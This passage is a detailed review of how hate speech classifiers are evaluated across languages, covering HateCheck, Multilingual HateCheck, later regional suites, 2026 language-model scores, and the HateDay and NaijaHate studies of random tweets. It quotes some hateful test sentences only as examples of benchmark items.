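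The table shows average macro F1 on other posts from the same local dataset. Annotators wrote the English posts in these results to fool classifiers.

| Language | Local model, 20 posts | 200 posts | 2,000 posts | English first, 20 posts | 200 posts | 2,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
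| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

A few hundred local posts provided most of the benefit. The Italian model's score rose by 0.33 between 20 and 200 posts, but by only 0.06 over the next 1,800. Hindi was the exception. Its local model started at 0.47, the score a program would get on that dataset by never flagging anything, and reached only 0.60 after 2,000 posts.

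Röttger and colleagues described the diminishing returns with a regression in which F is macro F1 and N is the number of local posts:

F = β₀ + β₁ ln N

For the local Spanish model, β₀ is 0.288 and β₁ is 0.079. The equation predicts that doubling the data adds β₁ × ln 2, or about 5.5 points, both from 10 posts to 20 and from 1,000 to 2,000. To gain one point, a team has to multiply its data by e^(0.01 ÷ 0.079), or about 1.13, which takes about 27 more posts if it has 200 and about 270 more if it has 2,000. The real curve flattens even faster. At 2,000 posts, the model scored 0.84, while the equation predicts 0.89.

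Training on English first helped most when local data was scarce. With 20 local posts, it raised macro F1 by up to 0.26. In Portuguese, 100 local posts after English training worked as well as 300 without it. From about 200 local posts onwards, models with and without English training performed similarly, and by 2,000 the models trained only on local data were often slightly ahead. With no local posts, transfer from English reportedly did worse than simple baselines such as guessing.

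The results changed when the researchers tested the same models on Multilingual HateCheck, whose sentences cover many more topics and groups than the training data. With 20 Italian posts, the local model scored 0.29, the model first trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets scored 0.55, and the model first trained on the hand-written English posts scored 0.79. The hand-written posts may have taught the model more about hate speech, but they also resembled the test's short sentences, which were written to challenge classifiers.

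In Hindi and Arabic, training on more local data made the models worse on this test. The score of the Arabic model trained first on the hand-written English posts fell from 0.60 with 20 local posts to 0.31 with 2,000, while its score on the local dataset rose from 0.52 to 0.70. Röttger and colleagues blame the narrow local datasets. The Hindi tweets were collected from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones were collected using keywords connected with hatred between Islamic sects.

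The proportion of hateful posts probably contributed. Only 12% of the Hindi tweets and 23% of the Arabic ones were hateful, compared with about 70% of the test sentences, so a model that had learned to flag few posts would do badly. The definitions may also have mattered. The researchers say their definition of hate speech is consistent across the five datasets, but three of these are the Italian, Portuguese and Spanish datasets whose definitions differ on women, Roma and fat people.

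The paper recommends labelling a small set first, checking how much it helps, and then looking for different kinds of posts before labelling more of the same. This would save money and spare annotators from reading thousands of hateful posts for little benefit. The savings are smaller than the training figures suggest, though, because in most of the languages the experiment also used 500 labelled posts to tune the models and 2,000 to test them. A team that labelled only 200 posts could not reliably tell whether its classifier worked.

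The five languages are also far from the hardest cases. All have many millions of speakers and a language model of their own, which most languages lack. Even the broadest multilingual model in the study was trained on only about 100 languages, and 200 labelled posts might help much less for a language it wasn't trained on.

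## HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck

HateCheck is a collection of short sentences written to expose the failures of hate speech classifiers that rely on individual words. A classifier can score well on ordinary test data by learning which words tend to appear in hateful posts, but it will then fail on sentences that use those words differently, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Most datasets contain too few of these sentences to lower its score much. Röttger and colleagues presented HateCheck for English in 2021, and Multilingual HateCheck added ten more languages in 2022.

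Both suites use functional testing, a method from software engineering in which testers give a program chosen inputs and check its outputs without looking at how it works. Each test in HateCheck is a set of sentences that share one feature and one correct label. If a classifier flags both hateful and harmless sentences that contain swearing, its developers learn that it is reacting to the swearing, which they could not tell from an overall F1 score.

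### Choosing the tests

To find out what classifiers get wrong, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate themselves. Several said that classifiers have trouble with counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. One described people who quote a hateful remark to call out its author and then have their own post "picked up by the system".

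HateCheck has 29 tests, chosen from a list of 59. It leaves out tests that needed images or a conversation for context, and those whose correct label was in dispute, such as jokes. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and hate disguised by misspelling. The other 11 contain contrastive non-hate, which means harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

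Most of the sentences in HateCheck come from templates with a gap for a slur or for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others made from the same template, which left 3,728. Annotators agree on the remaining labels unusually often, but only because the suite excludes sentences that people disagree about.

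### Four classifiers in 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, one trained on the tweet dataset of Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues and the other on that of Founta and colleagues. They also tested Perspective's identity attack score and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system labelled correctly. For comparison, the last column gives the results for a program that labels everything hateful.

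| Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 | 100 |
| All non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 | 0 |
| All | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 | 68.8 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 0 |
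| Counter speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 | 0 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 | 0 |

On HateCheck, both BERT models were less accurate than a program that flags everything, although each had a macro F1 of about 0.70 on test tweets from its own dataset. Perspective was the most accurate overall but flagged nearly all the sentences that negate a hateful statement. SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences mainly because it flagged few sentences of any kind.

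Three of the four classifiers correctly labeled swearing alone as non-hateful, but they also labeled sentences that rejected a hateful phrase as hate speech. The BERT model trained on Davidson's data labeled most neutral sentences like "We are a group of [group]" as hateful.

The same BERT model correctly labelled all 15 sentences with a reclaimed "bitch" but none of the 47 with reclaimed anti-gay slurs. It had probably learned its annotators' habit of treating homophobic slurs as hateful and derogatory words for women as merely offensive, and nothing about how slurs are reclaimed.

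The same tendency may explain why the model was so much less accurate on sentences about women. When sentences differed only in the group they mentioned, it classified 35% correctly for women and between 69% and 74% for the other six groups. The model trained on Founta's data was least accurate for disabled people, at 37%. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group.

### One template, seven groups

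Multilingual HateCheck contains 36,582 sentences in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, a native speaker who had already worked on hate speech wrote the sentences. These experts started from the English suite but changed idioms, slurs and swearing to suit their own language. Each language has 27 tests, except Mandarin, which has 25. Arabic and Mandarin have their own tests for disguised spellings, such as Arabic written in Latin letters.

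About 89% of the sentences come from templates, which are harder to write in languages where more words change form with case or gender. In German, "the Jew" is *der Jude* as the subject of a sentence and *den Juden* as its object, so the template's placeholder has to specify the case. The Italian data file, *hatecheck italian*, has separate masculine and feminine versions of "I hate [group]".

The first template in the Polish file, *hatecheck polish*, is "Nienawidzę [group]" ("I hate [group]"), and the second is "Naprawdę nie znoszę [group] jak ty" ("I really can't stand [group] like you"). All the sentences produced from these templates have the gold label "hateful". The table shows how many of the three annotators agreed.

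| Group | "I hate …" | "I really can't stand … like you" |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Asian people | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Disabled people | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Jews | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Immigrants | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Women | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Trans people | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Every annotator called the first template hateful. The second addresses one person, so a reader could take it as a personal quarrel, and for three of the groups, one annotator did not call it hateful.

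Templates make it easy to compare groups, because a classifier that gives different answers to versions of the same sentence can only be reacting to the group's name. But they also make the suite less varied than its size suggests, since seven versions of one sentence don't provide independent evidence.

### Tests that depend on the definition

Some of the tests are difficult only because Röttger and colleagues count only abuse of protected groups and their members as hate speech. The table gives an example of each, with the suite's test numbers. The Polish, German and Italian examples are translated.

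| Test | Example | Gold label | Is it abuse of any kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing (F8) | "F*** all Jews" | Hateful | Yes |
| Harmless swearing (F9) | "I've never had such a good f***" | Not hateful | No |
| Counter speech that quotes hate (F18) | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | Not hateful | No |
| Counter speech that refers to hate (F19) | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | Not hateful | No |
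| Abuse of objects (F20) | "This set of exercises is so nauseating" | Not hateful | No |
| Abuse of individuals (F21) | "I hate you" | Not hateful | Yes |
| Abuse of non-protected groups (F22) | "I really can't stand politicians like you" | Not hateful | Yes |

A classifier's mistakes on these tests suggest which related concept it has learned instead of hate speech. One that detects profanity will flag the harmless swearing. One that detects abuse won't flag the swearing, but will flag "I hate you" and the sentence about politicians. One that detects hostile words near the name of a group will flag counter speech.

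### XTC's results

To demonstrate the suite, Röttger and colleagues tested XTC, a version of the multilingual model XLM-T that they had trained on the merged Italian, Portuguese and Spanish tweets described in the previous section. The training data included no labelled hate speech in the suite's other seven languages. On test tweets from the same three datasets, XTC's macro F1 was 0.85 for Spanish, 0.76 for Italian and 0.73 for Portuguese.

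| Language | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.818 | 0.611 | 0.715 |
| Italian | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.696 |
| Spanish | 0.799 | 0.591 | 0.695 |
| German | 0.826 | 0.552 | 0.689 |
| Portuguese | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.685 |
| French | 0.826 | 0.526 | 0.676 |
| Dutch | 0.801 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Polish | 0.761 | 0.564 | 0.662 |
| Arabic | 0.791 | 0.398 | 0.594 |
| Hindi | 0.785 | 0.377 | 0.581 |

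The scores for hateful sentences look good until one compares them with a program that flags everything. Its recall would be 1, and its precision would be 0.697, the share of the sentences that are hateful:

F1 = 2 × 0.697 × 1 ÷ (0.697 + 1) ≈ 0.82

XTC scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so on this measure it did about as well as a program that does not read the text. Röttger and colleagues point out that F1 was higher for hateful than for non-hateful sentences in every language. Labelling sentences by coin toss would also give a higher F1 for hateful sentences (0.58, against 0.38 for the others), because the suite contains more of them.

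The other two columns are more informative. The program that flags everything has an F1 of 0 for non-hateful sentences and a macro F1 of 0.41, which XTC clearly beat in every language. In Hindi, however, XTC's score for non-hateful sentences was no better than the coin's. (The paper's running text gives this Hindi score as 39.8, but its results table has 37.7.)

The next table shows the percentage of sentences XTC labelled correctly in the tests that depend on the definition, plus negated hate. All figures are rounded down.

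| Language | Hate with swearing | Harmless swearing | Negated hate | Counter speech, quoting | Counter speech, referring | Objects | Individuals | Non-protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 94 | 61 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 53 | 56 | 27 |
| Dutch | 83 | 91 | 33 | 47 | 32 | 73 | 66 | 47 |
| French | 91 | 77 | 27 | 22 | 18 | 72 | 72 | 55 |
| German | 90 | 91 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 66 | 67 | 33 |
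| Hindi | 80 | 57 | 10 | 17 | 13 | 49 | 41 | 26 |
| Italian | 80 | 79 | 33 | 37 | 31 | 73 | 60 | 56 |
| Mandarin | 97 | 74 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 70 | 52 | 38 |
| Polish | 79 | 92 | 35 | 61 | 44 | 87 | 90 | 61 |
| Portuguese | 94 | 79 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 70 | 55 | 44 |
| Spanish | 75 | 99 | 35 | 40 | 64 | 86 | 92 | 70 |

XTC handled swearing fairly well, but in nearly every language it flagged most counter speech, meaning replies that condemn hate. In Arabic, it flagged about nine in ten such replies. A platform that relied on XTC would often have punished people for objecting to hate.

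In all ten languages, XTC was less accurate on abuse of non-protected groups than on abuse of individuals. It seems to have learned that hate speech attacks a group, but not which groups are protected. The sentence about politicians is therefore harder for it to classify than "I hate you", although both are labelled non-hateful because neither targets a protected group.

XTC did best on abuse of individuals in Polish and Spanish, partly because it flagged less text in those languages. It also missed 49% of the Polish sentences with hateful slurs and 57% of the Spanish ones. Some of the differences between languages are therefore due to threshold. Röttger and colleagues conclude that a multilingual model may need separate calibration for each language.

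XTC recognised fewer slurs in Spanish than in any other language, even though Spanish was one of the three languages it was trained on. The training labels are a likely reason. The Spanish annotators looked only for hatred of women and immigrants, while the Spanish tests cover women and six other groups: Black people, gay people, trans people, Indigenous people, Jews and disabled people. The Portuguese training data used a much broader definition of hate speech, and XTC recognised more slurs in Portuguese (77%) than in any other language.

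Accuracy also varied by group within a language. In French, macro F1 was 0.71 for sentences about women and 0.56 for the same sentences about gay people. The lowest score was for disabled people in Italian and for Black people in Mandarin. Correcting a bias in one language would therefore not necessarily help in another.

Scores are less comparable between languages because the experts adapted the sentences instead of translating them. Mandarin had the highest overall score even though there were no Mandarin training labels. Röttger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the large amount of Mandarin text in the underlying model's pretraining data. Hindi had the lowest score, and its sentences are in Latin letters, which may have made them harder to recognise.

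### When annotators rejected the gold label

Three crowdworkers checked every sentence in Multilingual HateCheck, using guidelines that included the definition of hate speech. In each language, there were some sentences for which at least two of the three rejected the expert's label.

| Language | Share of labels rejected | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.73% | 27 |
| Polish | 2.04% | 78 |
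| Spanish | 2.40% | 90 |
| Portuguese | 4.12% | 152 |
| German | 4.20% | 153 |
| Hindi | 4.88% | 174 |
| Arabic | 7.05% | 252 |
| Dutch | 9.61% | 362 |
| Mandarin | 11.48% | 388 |
| French | 21.22% | 789 |

The language experts reviewed these cases and concluded that most arose because annotators had not followed the guidelines. Annotators often confused hate with general abuse, for example by labelling attacks on non-protected targets as hateful. Röttger and colleagues therefore kept all the sentences, whereas they had removed disputed ones from the English suite.

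These mistakes may also reflect a wider concept of hate than the guidelines allow, since someone who calls "I hate you" hateful is using the word in its everyday sense. Under prescriptive annotation, the label is still an error. But if many people make the same error, the guidelines define a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, and telling annotators to pay more attention may not be enough.

This reading probably explains only part of the disagreement. The French suite has about 195 sentences that abuse objects, individuals or non-protected groups, so these can account for at most a quarter of the 789 disputed French sentences. The Italian annotators rejected only 27 labels in the whole suite, so they must have accepted at least 86% of the labels on the same kinds of sentence. French and Italian speakers are unlikely to have such different concepts of hate. Differences in how carefully the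 two teams worked more plausibly explain most of the gap.

Röttger and colleagues do not break the disagreements down by test, but they released every annotator's label and marked the disputed sentences, so anyone can count the mistakes of each kind or score a classifier without the disputed cases. This could matter a great deal in French, where the annotators' majority vote would be only 79% accurate on the full suite.

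### Perspective's identity attack score

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, a commercial service, using its identity attack score rather than its toxicity score, because toxicity includes swearing and abuse of any target. A perfect toxicity classifier would flag "I hate you", and the suite would count that as a mistake. The toxicity score was available in all ten languages, but the identity attack score covered only German, Italian and Portuguese. The table shows results from February 2022, with scores of 50% or more counted as hateful.

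| Language | Perspective: F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro F1 | XTC: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.841 | 0.549 | 0.695 | 0.689 |
| Italian | 0.696 | 0.612 | 0.654 | 0.696 |
| Portuguese | 0.842 | 0.476 | 0.659 | 0.685 |

According to the paper's main text, XTC consistently outperformed Perspective in these languages, but Perspective was very slightly ahead in German. XTC had a larger lead on test tweets from the Italian and Portuguese datasets, where it had the advantage of training on similar tweets. In Portuguese, its macro F1 was 0.733 and Perspective's was 0.641. An appendix mistakenly gives XTC's Portuguese score as 0.847, which is its Spanish score in the other tables, and this makes its lead look more than twice as large as it was.

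Jigsaw commissioned Multilingual HateCheck from the company Rewire, where all five authors worked on it. The published results are unfavorable to Jigsaw's own product, Perspective. Still, the project left Perspective's main score untested in ten languages, and a separate test suite for toxicity would have been useful to the many researchers who relied on that score.

### Later suites

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A classifier could pass every test and still fail on real posts, which are longer and less clear than the test sentences. Those in Multilingual HateCheck average 8.5 words. Interviews in three Western countries informed the choice of tests, so the tests may also miss problems that matter more elsewhere.

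*HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) addressed one such problem, the mixing of languages and scripts. It adapted 28 of the English tests to Hindi and added six new ones, including tests of Hindi in Latin letters, English in Hindi letters and sentences that switch between the two languages. One version of mBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT, recognised 69% of the hateful sentences in the ordinary tests but only 14% in the new ones. Perspective's rate fell from 70% to 30%. Across the whole suite, none of the three classifiers tested was as accurate as a program that flags everything as hateful, which would be right 76% of the time.

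The suite also shows the risk of changing a definition without changing the labels. Das and colleagues adopted the UN's definition, which covers attacks based on any "other identity factor", but kept the test that labels abuse of non-protected groups as not hateful. Because the definition is open-ended, it is unclear which groups count as non-protected.

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, criticised the templates for putting different groups into the same sentence, when people attack immigrants as criminals but trans people over their sexuality. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 5,874 English sentences with more variety, and kept the 4,731 that a second model classified as fitting their test and label.

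Automatic checking did not catch every error. Jin and colleagues' first example of abuse of non-protected groups is "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society", labelled "not hateful". The sentence is hateful under HateCheck's definition, which protects people on the basis of sexual orientation. A language model that writes tests can apply a different definition of who is protected.

SGHateCheck covers four languages used in Singapore: Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, a local variety of English. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws to decide which groups to protect, so the protected groups include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand. Translators worked from language models' drafts of 655 templates, and native speakers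 checked the resulting sentences.

Ng and colleagues also had a language model write new sentences. Annotators judged whether these fitted the intended test, and the average score was 0.70 out of 1 in Thai but only 0.47 in Indonesian. The benchmark below uses the translated templates and shows F1 for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini, Google's smaller open model Gemma, and DeepSeek.

| Language | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | DeepSeek |
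|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Tamil | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Malay | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Mandarin | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Singlish | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Accuracy differs too much between o3 and DeepSeek to generalize about "large language models". Without further training, the models generally did well on threats and slurs and worst on the two counter speech tests. Counter speech had also been one of XTC's main weaknesses, along with negated hate. Training on local hate speech data helped in some languages and hurt in others. It raised Gemma's F1 by about 12 points in Singlish but lowered it by 12 in Mandarin, where the training posts may have lacked the disguised spellings found in the tests.

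### How current models score in English

Small open models still made many mistakes on counter speech in 2025. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck error rates for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. On counter speech that quotes hate, the error rates were 94% for Llama-3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5, all higher than those of the BERT models in 2021. On counter speech that refers to hate, Mistral's error rate was 42%, compared with about 70% for both BERT models. Llama-3 also mislabelled about 60% of the abuse aimed at individuals and non-protected groups.

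The models that *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested in September 2026 did far better. The paper used balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences, so a program that flags every sentence as hateful scores 0.5. The 2021 scores in the table are calculated from the accuracies given earlier.

| Classifier | Year tested | Balanced accuracy |
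|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson) | 2020–21 | 0.56 |
| BERT (Founta) | 2020–21 | 0.57 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 2020 | 0.69 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 0.953 |
| Hy4 Preview | 2026 | 0.959 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2026 | 0.966 |

HateCheck has been public since 2021, so part of the gain could come from these models having seen its sentences during training. But the gain is probably too large to come from memorization alone. Even MiniMax, the weakest of the four, correctly labelled 84% of the counter speech that quotes hate, compared with 16% for Perspective. All four models come from Chinese companies, and the study did not include the leading American models.

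Some of the remaining errors seem to come from applying a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such cases. In 24 of them, the models labelled abuse of an individual or a non-protected group as hateful, as in "You are human garbage". The experts found the same confusion among Multilingual HateCheck's annotators. The prompt asked for "hate speech" without defining it or mentioning that HateCheck excludes general abuse.

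Other errors depended on the group. To measure them, Wang and Song took the 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups and calculated, for each group:

excess misses = average over templates of (miss for this group − average miss for the other six)

A miss counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the total for women before averaging. If the model also misses the version about Muslims, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure could be chance.

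The models' stated reasons suggest a cause for their errors. In Hy4's explanations, "I really can't stand women like you" was personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people was an attack on a group. Its explanations switched in this way in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this pattern is regular enough to take seriously.

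Some of these sentences are also more ambiguous than their labels suggest. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the characteristic, so a threat against "that woman" is weaker evidence of hatred for a group. One of the three Polish annotators rejected the "women like you" sentence. But ambiguity doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

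Wang and Song then retested these templates with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. They did not retest the sentences that abuse individuals or non-protected groups, where a definition might have helped most.

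For immigrants, the definition raised Hy4's excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The reason given in its output was that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, but the definition does not name them. Hy4 applied the definition more literally than intended, and the suite scored those answers as errors.

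## What a random day of Twitter shows about confusing offence with hate

HateCheck's sentences are short and clear, and about 70% of them are hateful. On a real platform, almost every post is harmless, and most insults are unrelated to race or religion. Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay to test classifiers on that mixture, using tweets posted on 21 September 2022.

### One day in eight languages

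HateDay contains 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). The team drew them at random from a single day instead of searching for slurs or topics, so the share of hate in the sample is an estimate of its share on Twitter that day.

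Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet was hateful if it attacked people for their identity, and offensive if it contained insults or swearing without such an attack.

On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every language, from 2.5 times as many in French to 19 times as many in Portuguese.

Even a random sample of 20,000 tweets contains few hateful ones. The annotators found only 31 for Kenya, and another sample of the same size could easily have had 21 or 44. A single day's news can also change how much hate people post and whom they target.

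The annotators' high raw agreement is a poor measure of how well they recognised hate, because nearly all the tweets were neutral. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, so even trained native speakers with detailed guidelines agreed only moderately.

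### The same classifiers on three kinds of test

Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available classifiers on HateDay, academic datasets and HateCheck, and measured their average precision. A classifier that guesses at random would score roughly the share of posts that are hateful, so the chance level differs greatly between the three tests.

| Test | Average precision | Approximate chance level |
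|---|---|---|
| Random tweets (HateDay) | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Academic datasets | 40% | 31% for English datasets |
| HateCheck | 87.2% | 70% |

The team concludes that academic datasets make classifiers look far better than they are in real use. This is true for a platform that wants to know how many of its removals would be mistakes, but the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% does not measure how much worse the classifiers are at recognising hate in real posts.

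Precision, like F1, falls when hate is rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. A classifier that finds half of all hateful posts and wrongly flags 3.4% of the others has a precision of 97% if 70% of posts are hateful, 87% if 31% are, and about 9% if 0.7% are. These figures use a single cutoff, so they can't be compared directly with average precision, but they show that rarity alone could produce a fall as large as the one observed.

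The 40% on academic datasets is much lower than this calculation would suggest, probably because the harmless posts in those datasets are harder to classify than the harmless posts in a random sample of tweets. Researchers who search for slurs collect many harmless posts that contain slurs, whereas a random tweet is more likely to be about an everyday topic such as football.

The language models tested in HateDay were small models from 2024. The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, which caught much of the hate but with very low precision.

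### How offensive posts crowd out hateful ones

Offensive posts caused many of the mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that classifiers scored highest for hate in each sample, and on average 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. In the 2026 study, offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5%. A platform therefore can't avoid these mistakes by acting only on the highest scores. The remaining false alarms in the 2026 study were mainly tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling.

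The damage from confusing offence with hate depends on how common offensive posts are. The table assumes that 700 of 100,000 posts are hateful, the HateDay average, and that a classifier flags 80% of hateful posts, 20% of offensive posts and 0.5% of neutral ones. These flagging rates are fairly generous. The columns use the French and Portuguese ratios of offensive to hateful posts.

| | Offensive posts 2.5 times as common as hateful | Offensive posts 19 times as common |
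|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 560 of 700 | 560 of 700 |
| Offensive posts flagged | 350 of 1,750 | 2,660 of 13,300 |
| Neutral posts flagged | 488 of 97,550 | 430 of 86,000 |
| All posts flagged | 1,398 | 3,650 |
| Precision | 40% | 15% |

The classifier works the same way in both columns, but only about one in seven of its flags is correct in the second. If it flagged offensive posts as rarely as neutral ones, its precision would be 53% in both columns. The rarity of hate therefore accounts for 47 points of lost precision, and confusion with offensive language accounts for another 13 in the first column and 38 in the second.

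This would not be visible in a typical dataset. If 33% of posts were hateful, 17% offensive and 50% neutral, the same classifier would have a precision of 88%. Those proportions come from a keyword-based sample of Nigerian tweets that several of the same researchers collected for an earlier study.

### The earlier study of Nigeria

For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) recruited four annotators, one from each of Nigeria's four largest ethnic groups (Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani). The annotators labelled 35,976 tweets by users in Nigeria, including 30,000 chosen at random. Of the random tweets, 49 (0.16%) were hateful and 1.6% were offensive, so offensive tweets were about ten times as common as hateful ones.

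The researchers had also collected a keyword sample by searching for tweets with 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for groups that are often attacked. Only about 6% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained any of these search words, compared with 92.5% of those in the keyword sample. A classifier trained on such a keyword sample learns mostly about a kind of hate speech that is rare on Nigerian Twitter.

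To train better classifiers, the researchers repeatedly used a model to find tweets that were likely to be hateful, labelled them and retrained the model. About 72% of the hateful tweets found this way contained none of the search keywords. Classifiers trained on this more varied sample did better on random tweets than those trained on the keyword sample when both samples had the same number of tweets and the same share of each label.

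The next table gives the average precision of four systems on two sets of Nigerian tweets. The first set contains tweets that at least one of the study's ten trained models had scored highly. Half of these tweets were hateful.

| System | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, trained on NaijaHate | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Perspective | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 60.3% | 3.1% |
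| XLM-T, trained on American posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.16% |

The share of hate differs between the two columns, so comparing scores across them has the same problem as comparing HateDay with HateCheck. Within a column the share is the same, so the gap between 34.0% and 4.3% is a real difference in performance. Local training data helped a great deal. The model trained on American posts gave very high scores to a common Hausa greeting because the greeting contains a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur.

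Even the best local models were too inaccurate to remove posts automatically. The team's own Nigerian model reached an F1 of 0.395 at its best cutoff.

The success of local training may not carry over to new tweets. For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues tested a World Bank classifier for Nigerian tweets, apparently from the NaijaHate project, on 30,000 tweets from Nigeria. Perspective did best on that sample, with an average precision of 5%, so the local classifier must have scored no higher. Both Nigerian samples contain only about 50 hateful tweets, which makes the scores unstable, but a fall from about 34% to 5% or less is hard to explain by chance alone. The two projects also defined hate speech differently, which may account for part of the fall.

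### Whether a political attack is hate speech

HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, and they make up 66% of its German hate speech. Multilingual HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, leaves politics off its list of protected characteristics, although Röttger also worked on HateDay.

This limits how well a classifier that follows Multilingual HateCheck's definition can do on HateDay. If it applied that definition perfectly to the German tweets, it would rank the 34% of hateful tweets that are not political at the top, and the political ones would be scattered among everything else. Its average precision would be about 35%, with roughly 65 points lost because the two projects treat politics differently.

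The definition of hate also affects an imperfect classifier's scores. In the French column of the worked example, suppose that 410 of the 700 hateful posts attack political groups and that the classifier flags these at the same rate as the other hateful posts. If politics is then removed from the definition, the classifier flags the same 1,398 posts, but only 232 of them count as hateful, so its precision falls from 40% to 17%. For a second classifier that finds 80% of the other hate but ignores political attacks, the change would raise recall from 33% to 80%.

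The 2026 study provides a partial test with real tweets. Its annotators followed Twitter's policy as of September 2022, which did not protect political groups. The published dataset now has separate columns for two definitions of hate. According to Tonneau's documentation, one "includes political hate" and the other "excludes political hate".

When the definition excluded political groups, the average share of tweets that were hateful fell from 0.7% to 0.29%, and the German share fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. The narrower definition explains only part of the difference between the studies. Removing 66% of the German hate would have left 0.34%, and in Kenya the share rose from 0.16% to 0.20%, which a narrower definition cannot cause. The 2026 study also used more tweets, and its lead researcher rechecked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful.

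Perspective's identity attack score was the best conventional classifier in all eight languages under the narrower definition. The table shows its average precision for each language.

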